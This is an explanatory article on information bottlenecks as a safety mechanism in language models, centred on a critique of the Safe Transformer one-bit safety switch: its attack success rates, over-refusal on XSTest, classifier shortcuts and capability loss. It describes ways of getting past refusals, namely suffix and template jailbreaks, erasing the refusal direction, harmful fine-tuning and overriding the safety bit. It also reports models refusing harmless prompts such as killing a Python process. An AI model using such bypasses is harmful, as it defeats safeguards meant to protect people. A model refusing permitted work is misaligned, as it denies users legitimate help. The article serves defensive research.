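# Information bottlenecks as a safety mechanism in neural networks

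## What an information bottleneck is and how its effects are measured

An information bottleneck is a constraint on a neural network that makes an internal representation keep what predicts a chosen target and drop the rest of the input. The idea comes from information theory, where *The information bottleneck method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 1999) proposed it as a way to define which part of a signal is relevant. Machine-learning researchers later found ways to train neural networks with it, and several groups have since built bottlenecks into language models for safety. They want the models to refuse harmful requests, resist tampering or lose dangerous knowledge, and they hope to preserve general ability.

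### Layers, hidden states and the residual stream

The language models in question are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a token's vector at any point in the stack is called its hidden state. In each layer, attention brings in information from the hidden states of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each hidden state separately. After the last layer, a matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token.

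A layer does not replace the hidden state. As Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, set it out, each layer computes updates and adds them to what was already there:

hidden state after layer ℓ = hidden state after layer ℓ−1 + attention update + feed-forward update

The hidden state is a running sum of the original token vector and everything the layers have added so far. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers pass information through it. It is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and can be tens of thousands wide in large ones. Whatever one layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it.

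That persistence makes information harder to limit. Suppose an engineer compresses the hidden state after layer 8 to a few numbers and adds the result back to the stream. Layer 9 still receives all the original information, because the old hidden state is part of the sum. A bypass path is any route like this that carries information to later layers without going through the bottleneck. To close it, the compressed version has to replace the hidden state at every token position, because attention in later layers can read from any position left uncompressed.

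Researchers also treat hidden states as points in a space and look for meaningful directions in that space. The refusal direction is one that largely governs whether a model refuses. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found one in each of 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless instructions from the average for harmful ones. Erasing that component stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones, such as a request to list the health benefits of yoga. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that refusal involves more than one direction. They computed directions for 11 sets of prompts, from hate speech to questions too vague to answer, and the cosine similarities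 between them were typically only 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 would mean the same direction. Yet pushing a model along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, with nearly the same trade-off between the two. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes a finding by Zhao and colleagues that harmfulness and refusal have separate directions, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after a jailbreak (a prompt written to get round refusals) has suppressed the refusal.

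A safety signal, meaning information about whether a request or response is harmful, can evidently take up very little of the residual stream. A narrow channel could therefore plausibly carry it, but its small size also makes it easy to remove.

### Mutual information

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Picking out one of four equally likely inputs takes 2 bits, and one of eight takes 3. The mutual information between two quantities X and Y is the average number of bits by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other:

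I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ]

Here H(X), the entropy of X, is the uncertainty about X before one learns Y, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterward. Mutual information is zero when X and Y are independent. Mutual information is a stricter measure than accuracy. If half of all requests are harmful and a filter correctly labels 90% of both harmful and harmless requests, its label provides only about 0.53 bits of information about the true label.

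Information bottlenecks are attractive for safety because of a theorem called the data processing inequality. If a representation Z depends only on the input X, perhaps with some added noise, then I(Z;Y) cannot exceed I(X;Y), and further processing of Z cannot raise it. Later layers that receive only Z therefore cannot restore what the bottleneck dropped from the input. But the theorem does not cover knowledge stored in the weights of those layers, so a model can lose the details of a question about explosives and still know the relevant chemistry.

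### The bottleneck objective

Tishby and colleagues start from the observation that compression needs a criterion of relevance. A transcript of speech takes far fewer bits than the sound recording and preserves every word, but it is useless to someone who wants to identify the speaker. Their solution is to name a second variable Y and count as relevant whatever predicts it. The compressed representation Z, or latent code, is then the one that minimises

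I(Z;X) − β I(Z;Y)

The first term is the number of bits the code retains about the input. The second rewards bits about the target, and β sets how much each of those bits counts relative to a bit about the input. At β = 0, the best code maps every input to the same point, and it becomes more detailed as β grows.

To illustrate the objective, let X be one of four equally likely requests, covering each combination of harmful or harmless and chemistry or computing. X therefore contains 2 bits of information. Let the target Y be the bit that records whether the request is harmful.

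| Latent code Z | I(Z;X) | I(Z;Y) | Value of the objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full copy of the request | 2 | 1 | 2 − β |
| Harm bit only | 1 | 1 | 1 − β |
| The same constant for every request | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The full copy is never optimal, since it contains one more bit of information about the input than the harm bit does and predicts the target no better. The harm bit has the lowest value when β is above 1, and the constant does when β is below 1, in which case the optimal bottleneck transmits nothing. The same is true for any data when β is below 1, because a code cannot contain more information about Y than about X. The objective therefore can never fall below zero, which a constant already achieves. When the target depends on the input only loosely, β has to be further above 1 before the optimal code carries any information.

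The winning code in this example keeps the safety signal but loses the topic, so a model given only that code could not answer even a harmless chemistry question. If the target had been the topic, the code would have kept whether the request was about chemistry or computing and dropped the safety signal. Every safety design therefore has to provide separate capacity for task content, the information a model needs to answer a request well.

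### A version that a network can learn

One can compute mutual information by hand for four inputs, but it is generally intractable for hidden states of thousands of numbers. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced both mutual information terms with bounds that ordinary training can optimise.

Their encoder is a network that turns an input x into a mean μ and a spread σ instead of a single code. The code is a random draw, z = μ + σε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise. A second network, the decoder, predicts the target from z. There is also a prior r(z), a fixed distribution that takes no account of the input, usually a standard Gaussian. Training minimises the average over examples of

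−log q(y|z) + β KL( p(z|x) ‖ r(z) )

The first term is the usual prediction error. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another and is zero only when the two are identical. An encoder that produces the prior for every input incurs no penalty but transmits no information about the input. To distinguish between inputs, it has to move μ or shrink σ, which increases the penalty.

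Averaged over inputs, the KL penalty equals the mutual information I(Z;X) plus the divergence between the overall distribution of codes and the prior. This divergence is never negative, so the average penalty is an upper bound on the mutual information. If the average penalty is 5 bits, the code carries at most 5 bits about the input. However, the bound is an average over a particular distribution of inputs, and an attacker can choose inputs that are rare in that distribution or absent from it. Limiting information also requires noise, because a single real number of unlimited precision can encode any amount of detail. Reducing a layer to a few dimensions is therefore not enough to limit it to a few bits.

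Alemi and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. At β = 0.001 the error rate was 1.13%, against 1.38% for the same kind of network without a bottleneck, so mild compression helped. Above roughly β = 0.01 the error rate rose sharply. At that point the code held less than the log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits needed to tell ten digits apart. The best results came when the bound on the code's information was between about 10 and 100 bits, well above this theoretical minimum. A network may need to transmit considerably more information than the answer itself contains, and language models have far more to transmit than the identity of a digit.

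Tishby and colleagues multiply the target term by β, so a large β means light compression. In the variational loss, β multiplies the compression term instead, so a large β means heavy compression, as Alemi and colleagues warn in a footnote. With their convention, the harm-bit code in the example above does worse than the constant when β is *above* 1. Not every variational loss follows this convention. *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) puts β on the target term, so interpreting a reported value of β requires checking the formula it belongs to.

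### Three uses in safety

Some designs train a model to encode whether a request is harmful in a designated part of its latent code, and train later layers to answer or refuse based on that signal. *Safe Transformer* (Feng, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) uses a single bit for the signal. People can read the decision and override it. However, the harmful knowledge stays in the model, so safety depends on the signal being correct and on later layers responding to it as trained.

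Other designs use the bottleneck to remove unwanted information, such as text that an attacker has slipped into a prompt, superficial features of an answer that mislead a reward model (a model that scores answers during training), or knowledge of a dangerous subject. These designs don't need to produce a verdict, because removing the information is itself the protection. Their weakness is that when harmful and harmless answers draw on the same facts, a bottleneck cannot remove those facts for one and keep them for the other.

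Designers can also leave the architecture unchanged and place the constraint where information already converges. Elhage and colleagues point out that a transformer's residual stream is crowded. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. If safety-relevant information converges at particular layers of a trained model, a constraint there could have a large effect with few added components. But crowding shows only that the stream's width is limited. This design also needs evidence that the safety-relevant information is concentrated at the constrained layer and cannot bypass it.

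### Attack success and over-refusal

Researchers usually measure protection by the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that still get a harmful answer. The attack may be the plain request or a jailbreak. If the model's weights are open, it may also be harmful fine-tuning, which removes the model's refusals by training it further on harmful examples.

The measured success rate of an attack depends on what counts as a harmful answer. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight common evaluators to the same 1,040 responses, which two Llama models had given under one automated attack. The success rate for a model ranged from 1.9% to 7.7% depending on the evaluator, while hand labels by one of the researchers gave 4.2% and 5.0%. Two of the evaluators disagreed about which model was more vulnerable. Matching on refusal phrases counts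 any answer without one as a success, whereas the criteria in *HarmBench* (2024), a widely used benchmark, exclude vague or very short answers and require an unambiguous instance of the behaviour. On one set of scores from 1 to 5, counting only the top score as a success, instead of everything from 3 upwards, cut the rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

Large gaps were more robust to the choice of evaluator. Under all eight evaluators, erasing the refusal direction succeeded more often than the automated attack, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A drop of tens of points after someone adds a bottleneck is therefore hard to attribute to the choice of evaluator, but a drop of two or three points is weak evidence unless the researchers have checked their evaluator against human labels.

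The measured success rate also depends on the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that researchers state whether a percentage is the share of single answers that succeed or the share of requests that succeed at least once in several tries. If each try independently has a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries is 64%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken mixing such figures to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. For this reason, rates from different papers are seldom comparable, and it is safer to compare models that one team tested in the same way.

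A model can achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, but it would be useless. Any report of an attack success rate therefore also needs the rate of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) is the standard test. It contains 250 handwritten safe prompts of ten types that are worded like dangerous ones, such as how to kill a Python process or where to buy a can of coke. It also has 200 unsafe counterparts to detect models that comply with everything. Llama 2, with the system prompt that Meta originally supplied, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6%. Ordinary users would see lower refusal rates, because the test's prompts are designed to provoke mistaken refusals. The results show whether a model responds to the meaning of a request or its vocabulary, which is especially relevant for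 a mechanism that compresses the request into a bit or two.

### Ability tests and the fine-tuned control

The loss on ordinary tasks after someone adds a safety mechanism is its capability cost. Four tests recur in the bottleneck experiments.

| Test | Task | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Multiple-choice questions in 57 school, university and professional subjects | 25% |
| HellaSwag | Choosing the most plausible of four continuations of a passage | 25% |
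| ARC-Easy | Multiple-choice science questions at school level | about 25% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics problems in words, with a number as the answer | near 0% |

Random guessing scores about 25% on MMLU, so a fall from 45% to 40% removes a quarter of the model's margin over chance. GSM8K tends to be more sensitive, because a solution takes several steps and one mistake spoils it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes five steps correctly in 77% of cases, but at 90% per step the figure is 59%. Some researchers also report perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts ordinary text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among ten. Perplexity averages over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict, so a model can lose a good deal of reasoning ability while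 its perplexity barely changes.

Comparing the finished model with the original can't show that a bottleneck caused any of these scores, because installing a bottleneck involves training, and training on new data changes both refusals and abilities by itself. The comparison therefore needs a fine-tuned control, which is the same model trained on similar data without the bottleneck. Feng and colleagues trained their control on only 9,000 helpful answers to ordinary instructions, yet its average attack success rate was 16.6%, down from 24.1% for the original model. On one pairing of questions and attack, the rate rose from 11% to 36%. Changes of that size could easily be mistaken for effects of a bottleneck. The control's training data must also match the bottleneck model's, because if only the bottleneck model trains on examples of refusal, those examples may account for its refusals.

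## Safe Transformer: passing the safety decision through one bit

In March 2026, Feng and colleagues published Safe Transformer, a module they inserted between the lower and upper layers of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with about one billion parameters. The module classifies each prompt as safe or unsafe and records the result as a single bit, s. The upper layers, which produce the response, receive this bit and have learned to answer when s is 1 and refuse when s is 0. A developer can read the bit to see whether the classifier caused a refusal, or set it by hand to override the classifier.

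In the paper's tests, the module cut average attack success from 24% to about 2%. It also made the model refuse about two thirds of the harmless prompts in XSTest and solve a third fewer school mathematics problems. Whether an information bottleneck caused any of these changes depends on what information passes through the module and what bypasses it.

### The Free Transformer

The Safe Transformer adapts *The Free Transformer* (Fleuret, 2025), which was not designed for safety. An ordinary language model only chooses tokens. When it writes a film review, it has to infer from the words so far whether the review is positive or negative. The Free Transformer is meant to let a model make such decisions separately from choosing tokens. It draws a random 16-bit latent code for each token and feeds it into the middle of the network. Training can then give the codes meanings, such as "negative review".

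During training, an encoder reads the complete text and picks codes that fit it. During generation there is no complete text, so the model draws the codes for new tokens at random. If the encoder copied the text into the codes, the rest of the network would predict the text perfectly in training but be useless without the encoder. To prevent this, Fleuret added a KL penalty that applies whenever a token's code carries more than a set number of bits.

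A toy experiment shows the effect of that limit. Each training sequence was a line of underscores containing a block of eight identical letters at a random position, with exclamation marks scattered across the line. With a limit of 1/64 bit per token, the model behaved like an ordinary transformer. At 1/8 bit, the codes held the position of the block, and at 1 bit they also held the exclamation marks. At 8 bits, they held the whole sequence, and generation failed. Language models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters still worked with limits of up to 2 bits per token, but their scores on ordinary tasks collapsed at 4 bits.

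The bottleneck in the Free Transformer limits how much information the encoder can pass on about the text the model is supposed to predict. Information about the text so far still reaches the upper layers without passing through the bottleneck, because the hidden states continue upward alongside the codes. Safe Transformer uses a similar arrangement for a different purpose.

### From prompt to answer

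Safe Transformer processes a prompt in five steps.

1. The lower layers of Llama turn the prompt into hidden states h, one for each token.
2. An encoder reads these hidden states. It is bidirectional, so each position can draw on the whole prompt, including later tokens. A small "write-in" network then produces a score, or logit, for the safety bit and further logits for a set of unsupervised bits, u, which have no assigned meaning.
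3. The model sets s to 1 if the safety logit is above zero. It can use the logit at the last token or the average over all tokens. The same value of s then applies to every token of the prompt and the answer.
4. A "read-out" network converts s and u into a vector r at each position.
5. A cross-attention block combines r with the hidden states, and the upper layers turn the result into a prediction of the next token.

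In attention, each position compares its query with the keys of other positions and takes an average of their values, weighted by how well the keys match. Here the queries come from the prompt's hidden states, while the keys and values come from the latent code:

r = ReadOut(s, u)

h′ = CrossAttention(queries from h; keys and values from r)

next-token probabilities = UpperLayers(h′)

The Free Transformer adds the hidden states to the vectors computed from the code and uses the sum as keys and values. Safe Transformer uses only those vectors, without the hidden states, which makes it look more like a true bottleneck.

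### Two stages of training

In the first stage, Feng and colleagues froze the language model and trained the encoder and write-in network to classify 36,000 prompts, without any answers attached. They took 18,000 ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca-GPT4 and labelled them safe. The 18,000 unsafe prompts came from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of questions and answers with safety labels. The loss had two terms:

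L₁ = L_supervised + L_KL

The supervised term penalises wrong predictions of the safety label. The KL term pulls the unsupervised bits toward a uniform distribution. If the encoder sets one such bit to 1 with probability p, the penalty in bits is

KL = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The penalty is zero at p = 0.5, where the bit is a coin flip. It rises to 0.53 bits at p = 0.9 and to 1 bit when the encoder sets the bit with certainty. The encoder therefore incurs a penalty if it makes u depend on the prompt.

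On held-out prompts from the same two datasets, the classifier separated safe from unsafe almost perfectly. With the last-token rule, the average safety logit was about 17.0 for safe prompts and −14.3 for unsafe ones. A logit of −14.3 corresponds to a predicted probability of less than one in a million that the prompt is safe.

In the second stage, the group froze the encoder and trained the read-out network and the upper layers. For the upper layers they used LoRA, a method that learns small additions to a model's weight matrices and leaves the original weights alone. The data consisted of 9,000 Alpaca-GPT4 prompts, each of which appeared twice. With s = 1 it came with a helpful answer, and with s = 0 it came with one of twelve stock refusals, such as "I can't do that." The loss was the usual prediction error on the response tokens y, given the prompt x:

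L₂ = −Σ log q(yₜ | earlier response tokens, x, s, u)

Feng and colleagues call this contrastive training. It works because each prompt appears equally often with an answer and with a refusal, so the prompt has zero mutual information with which of the two will follow, while s provides the full 1 bit. The upper layers can therefore reduce their error only by relying on s. All 9,000 prompts are ordinary instructions, so this stage teaches the model to refuse purely in response to the bit and gives it no practice in recognising harm.

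When the researchers set s to 0 by hand, the model refused every prompt in XSTest, safe or unsafe. When they set it to 1 ("safe"), the model behaved much like the original Llama. It complied with 95.2% of the safe prompts and refused 39.0% of the unsafe ones, compared with 94.8% and 42.0% for the original.

### How the prompt reaches the upper layers

Feng and colleagues describe the unsupervised bits, u, as the route by which semantic information passes through the bottleneck. This is hard to reconcile with the generation algorithm in their appendix. Before producing the first token, the algorithm draws u uniformly at random for every position, including those in the prompt, and keeps these values for the whole answer. These values therefore carry no information about the prompt. Only s depends on the prompt, so the latent code carries at most one bit about the request. In the Free Transformer,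 by contrast, the encoder still sets the codes for the prompt, and only the codes for new tokens are random.

The training losses also do not reward the encoder for describing the prompt in u. The first-stage loss rewards it only for predicting the safety label and for making u as random as possible. In the second stage, the encoder is frozen.

The model can answer a question about photosynthesis, which takes far more information than one bit can carry, so the task content must bypass the bit. It most likely travels through a residual connection around the cross-attention block. As elsewhere in the residual stream, h′ would then be h plus whatever the attention drew from the latent code. The pseudocode for Safe Transformer doesn't show this addition, but pseudocode often omits it, and Fleuret leaves residual connections out of the Free Transformer's diagram for clarity although its blocks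 contain them. Some information could also travel in the attention weights, because h determines how much each position draws from each r. With random codes, however, the same weights would produce a different mixture on every run, and the upper layers could hardly recover a prompt from it.

An experiment by Feng and colleagues supports this interpretation. They fixed s at 1, generated answers with ten different draws of u, and always took the most probable next token, so that only u could change the text. A request for a short poem about spring produced up to ten different responses, one for health tips produced nine, and one for an explanation of photosynthesis produced six. The question about the capital of France got the same answer all ten times. The researchers conclude that u affects style and wording but not facts. If so, the facts in the prompt reach the upper layers without passing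 through u.

Safe Transformer is then best understood as a one-bit control channel beside an uncompressed residual stream. The bottleneck reduces the encoder's information about harm to a yes or a no, but it probably doesn't limit the information about the prompt that reaches the upper layers. Feng and colleagues suggest that the bottleneck stops attackers from manipulating the model's reasoning through the prompt. But if the upper layers still receive the complete request, they refuse because they have learned to refuse when s = 0, not because they lack the information to comply.

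### Results under attack

The group tested the model on three sets of harmful questions: AdversarialQA (500 questions), DangerousQA (200) and CatQA (550). They asked each question directly and in three jailbreak templates. The chain-of-thought template asks for step-by-step reasoning, the chain-of-utterances template embeds the question in a conversation, and the suffix template appends extra text. The table gives attack success rates in percent, with s set by the average logit.

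| Questions and attack | Base model | Fine-tuned control | Safe Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdversarialQA, direct | 33.2 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| AdversarialQA, chain of thought | 35.6 | 21.4 | 3.8 |
| AdversarialQA, chain of utterances | 10.8 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| AdversarialQA, suffix | 29.6 | 5.8 | 18.6 |
| DangerousQA, mean of four | 17.0 | 14.3 | 0.0 |
| CatQA, mean of four | 28.1 | 25.5 | 0.0 |
| Overall mean | 24.13 | 16.59 | 2.15 |

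Most of these reductions are far too large for the choice of evaluator to explain. The abstract describes attack success as near zero, which is accurate for DangerousQA and CatQA, where it never exceeded about 0.7% under any combination of attack and decision rule. All of the 2.15% average comes from AdversarialQA, and almost three quarters of it comes from the suffix attack.

Safe Transformer did much worse than the fine-tuned control on that attack. It gave harmful answers to 93 of the 500 questions (18.6%), while the control did so for 29 (5.8%). Safe Transformer's rate was slightly higher, at 20.4%, with the last-token rule. Feng and colleagues attribute the poor result to AdversarialQA differing from the classifier's training data and to the suffix shifting the safety logit further. Their explanation fits the design, because once a prompt has pushed the logit above zero, the only remaining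 protection is roughly that of the original Llama, which gave harmful answers to 29.6% of these prompts.

The templates were fixed in advance and not tailored to the safety bit. An attacker with access to the weights could set s to 1, as the authors acknowledge. An attacker who can compute the logit could instead search for suffixes that raise it, but the authors report no such search. This matters because defences often fail once attackers adapt to them. Nasr and colleagues, whose work Fomin discusses in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), bypassed twelve recent defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection by adapting their attacks.

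The model also makes its safety decision only once, before it starts to answer, so the bit doesn't change if the answer turns harmful halfway through. *Safety Alignment Can Be Not Superficial With Explicit Safety Signals* (Li and Kim, 2025) describes a model that instead uses a dedicated token to classify the request together with the answer so far, and repeats the classification at each step of generation. According to the project's web page, attack success fell from 93% to below 1% in several jailbreak settings. These tests differ from the Safe Transformer's, so the figures don't show that repeated checks work better than a single one, but they make repeated checking a natural variant to try.

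The fine-tuned control does not isolate the effect of the bottleneck, because Safe Transformer also trained on 9,000 refusals and 36,000 prompts labelled for safety, while the control had no safety data. The abstract nevertheless mentions "safety fine-tuning baselines". Some of the gap between 16.59% and 2.15% may come from the extra training.

### Refusals of harmless prompts

When the classifier set s, Safe Transformer refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest but complied with only about 32% of the safe ones, compared with 94.8% for the original Llama. One of the safe prompts it refused asked how to kill a Python process, and Feng and colleagues attribute the refusal to the word "kill". Safe Transformer's refusal rate on safe prompts, about 68%, is higher than even the roughly 60%, including partial refusals, that Röttger and colleagues found for Llama 2 with its original system prompt.

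XSTest can show whether the classifier improved the model's judgement or only made it more cautious. Röttger and colleagues wrote most of the unsafe prompts by making the smallest edit that turns a safe prompt into a dangerous one, such as replacing a Python process with a person. A model that can distinguish the two should do well on both. The original Llama responded appropriately to 94.8% of the safe prompts and 42.0% of the unsafe ones, an average of 68%. Safe Transformer responded appropriately to 32% of the safe prompts and 99.5% of the unsafe ones, an average of about 66%.

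Mutual information gives much the same result. If safe and unsafe prompts are equally common, the original model's choice to answer or refuse provides about 0.15 bits of information about whether an XSTest prompt is harmful, and Safe Transformer's choice provides about 0.17 bits. On these prompts, the module made a permissive model very cautious but hardly any better at telling harmful prompts from safe ones.

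Outside XSTest, the model could still often refuse people in security, medicine or law who use alarming words for legitimate reasons. It treats any logit above zero as safe, so a lower threshold would let more prompts through and might remove some of the over-refusal. The paper does not report how compliance and attack success change with the threshold, which would be easy to test because it requires no further training.

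### What the classifier learned

A shortcut in the training data could explain these refusals. Every safe prompt came from Alpaca-GPT4 and every unsafe prompt from PKU-SafeRLHF, so a classifier could label them all correctly by recognising their source, without detecting harm.

The two sources differ in more than their harmfulness. Ji and colleagues had the language model Alpaca3-70B write 63.6% of the prompts in PKU-SafeRLHF, and an uncensored model wrote another 14.0%. They generated prompts separately for each of 19 categories of harm and had Alpaca3-70B add context to some of them. Length and phrasing could therefore help identify a prompt's source. The labels are also indirect, because Ji and colleagues assessed pairs of questions and answers, not questions alone, and Feng and colleagues counted a prompt as unsafe if it had led to at least one unsafe answer. The answers came from models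 without dedicated safety training, which might give an unsafe answer to a fairly innocent question.

Other classifiers trained on data of this kind have learned such shortcuts. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained simple classifiers on the hidden states of several models, using Alpaca or a similar dataset for harmless prompts and standard safety benchmarks for harmful ones. The classifiers were over 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. The researchers then made the harmful prompts harmless but kept their sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. A classifier for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Alpaca and a benchmark called AdvBench, labelled only 20.6% of these rewritten prompts as harmless. When they paraphrased these prompts, accuracy rose to 96.0%, so the classifier had evidently learned the benchmark's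 phrasing. On the safe prompts in XSTest, the classifiers raised false alarms 40–80% of the time, a range that includes Safe Transformer's 68%.

Fomin measured the same problem across 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts. A classifier given the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin then trained harm classifiers on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. Their AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random malicious prompt above a random benign one, fell from 0.996 under ordinary testing to 0.912. Standard remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap. More diverse data would probably improve Feng and colleagues' classifier, as they expect, but Fomin's classifiers still performed worse on a new dataset after training on more than a dozen others.

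There is also evidence that Safe Transformer's classifier learned more than the difference between its two sources of training data. Neither source includes DangerousQA or CatQA, yet the classifier must have flagged nearly all of the prompts in them that the original Llama would have answered. Wang and colleagues' classifiers transferred much less well. One for Llama-3.1-8B, trained on Alpaca and BeaverTails, detected only 29% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench. Safe Transformer's 18,000 unsafe training prompts cover many kinds of harm, which may have helped its classifier learn to recognize a wide range of dangerous topics.

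However, a classifier that treats anything unlike an Alpaca instruction as unsafe would also be expected to succeed on harmful prompts. To rule out this explanation, the group would need harmless prompts from a third source that contain no alarming words. If the classifier accepts those but fails on XSTest, it relies on vocabulary. If it flags both, it has learned to recognise Alpaca. Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts would test whether it relies on phrasing. If it relies on any of these cues, the safety bit would still be readable, but it would not represent a judgement about harm.

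### The cost in ability

Feng and colleagues compared the three models on four ability tests. The table shows accuracy in percent. The last column shows what share of the control's above-chance accuracy Safe Transformer lost.

| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned control | Safe Transformer | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.1 | 33.6 | 24.0 | 29% |
| HellaSwag | 44.8 | 45.7 | 40.3 | 26% |
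| MMLU | 46.2 | 45.6 | 41.7 | 19% |
| ARC-Easy | 72.0 | 73.0 | 70.7 | 5% |

It is unclear whether these figures include the effects of over-refusal. The paper's caption for the table gives Safe Transformer's setting as "s* = 1 (auto mode)", which combines two different settings. Elsewhere, s* = 1 means that a person has set the bit to "safe", and automatic mode means that the classifier chooses. If the researchers fixed s at 1, the more literal reading, the scores measure how well the upper layers perform once the classifier has let a request through. Users would see lower scores if the classifier mistook ordinary questions for harmful ones. For example, if it wrongly stopped 10% of GSM8K problems, and these were no easier or harder than the rest, accuracy would fall from 24.0% to 21.6%.

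The Safe Transformer paper offers two explanations for the decline in mathematics. The training data contained no mathematics, and the bottleneck may compress away patterns of step-by-step reasoning. The paper's conclusion attributes most of the overall loss to the narrow training data. The fine-tuned control casts doubt on the simplest version of that explanation, because it trained on the same helpful answers, also without mathematics, and lost only 2.5 points on GSM8K, whereas Safe Transformer lost 12.1. A lack of mathematical data also cannot directly explain the result on the everyday passages of HellaSwag, where Safe Transformer lost nearly as large a share of its above-chance score as on GSM8K.

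Narrow data could still harm Safe Transformer more than the control. The control only had to adjust layers that already worked, while Safe Transformer also had to learn to use a newly inserted module. Training on 9,000 ordinary prompts may have been enough to make the module work on similar prompts but not on mathematics. The Free Transformer offers some support for this. Fleuret trained an 8-billion-parameter version from scratch on a trillion tokens, and it scored 33.1% on GSM8K and 62.3% on MMLU, against 32.1% and 59.2% for an ordinary transformer. Random codes in the middle of a network are evidently compatible with good reasoning when the whole network is trained with them from the start. Safe Transformer added them to an already trained model and used a different attention arrangement.

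The random codes may be part of the problem. In the experiment with ten draws of u, changing the code was enough to change the most probable token. That is harmless in a poem, but a single different token can spoil a calculation. If this explanation is correct, training and running the model with a constant u should improve GSM8K accuracy. Running the existing model several times with different draws would also show how many problems it solves only some of the time.

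A more decisive control would train a model on all 18,000 paired examples, with s given as a word in the prompt and no module inserted. If its GSM8K score also fell to about 24%, the paired refusals would be responsible. If the score stayed near 33%, the loss would come from the module or from the difficulty of training it on so little data. Researchers could separate those two causes by adding mathematics and reasoning examples to the second stage and retraining both models. If the gap closed, the result would support the paper's explanation, but if it persisted, that would suggest the architecture is the cause.

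### The same switch without a module

Si, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Switchable Safety Control in LLMs via Magic-Token-Guided Co-Training*, came close to running that control, though on a different model and with different data. They had Qwen3-8B write three responses to each of about 11,000 English prompts from a safety dataset: a lawful and helpful one, an unfiltered one and a refusal. They then fine-tuned the same model on all three, along with ordinary conversations, without changing its architecture. A random string of characters in the system prompt indicated which kind of response to give.

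The string worked as a switch across five English test sets. The refusal string produced a refusal 88.6% of the time and no unsafe answers, and the string for helpful responses produced safe and constructive answers in 95.8% of cases. The refusal rate is not directly comparable to Safe Transformer's 100% with s = 0, because Feng and colleagues paired refusals with ordinary prompts and so trained their model to refuse anything, while Si and colleagues used refusals only for prompts from the safety dataset.

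Training on contrasting responses also made the default behaviour safer. Si and colleagues scored each answer 2 if it was safe and constructive, 1 if it was a refusal and 0 if it was unsafe, then converted the total to a 100-point scale. The original Qwen3-8B scored 78.3. A version trained only on the helpful responses from the sets of three scored 93.0, and the version trained on all three, with the string for helpful responses, scored 97.6. These gains came from data alone, so a large improvement in safety after paired training is not evidence that a bottleneck contributed. Si and colleagues published no results for MMLU, GSM8K or similar tests, so it is unknown whether their method avoids Safe Transformer's loss of capability.

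Their switch does lack a classifier, so an outside moderation system has to decide when to insert the string for refusals, whereas Safe Transformer makes the decision itself. But Feng and colleagues could have used their classifier without the rest of the module. After the first stage of training, the original Llama is unchanged and the encoder already produces a safety logit. A developer could return a stock refusal whenever that logit is below zero and otherwise let the original model answer. This filter would refuse the same harmless prompts as Safe Transformer, but the model would keep its original abilities on every prompt let through, including its 36.1% on GSM8K. Feng and colleagues argue that combining the classifier and the switch in one component makes the model easier to inspect and control, and they suggest adding bits for programming language, persona or style. For a plain choice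 between answering and refusing, though, the filter would offer the same readable and adjustable bit with less loss of capability, so it is the most important baseline for Safe Transformer to outperform.

All of Safe Transformer's results come from one model with a billion parameters, and Feng and colleagues say they do not know how the design scales. No other group appears to have published a replication or a larger version. A larger model might reduce over-refusal by giving the encoder better hidden states, but it would also have more ability to lose if the inserted module interferes with reasoning.

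## Low-dimensional layers as a defence against activation steering

Safe Transformer's one-bit channel sits beside a residual stream that probably still carries the whole request. In *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025) narrowed the stream itself by inserting a linear autoencoder after the first layer of each of three chat models with roughly seven billion parameters. The autoencoder compresses every hidden state into fewer numbers and then expands it again. They aimed to stop activation steering, in which an attacker who has a model's weights shifts its hidden states along the refusal direction so that it complies with harmful requests.

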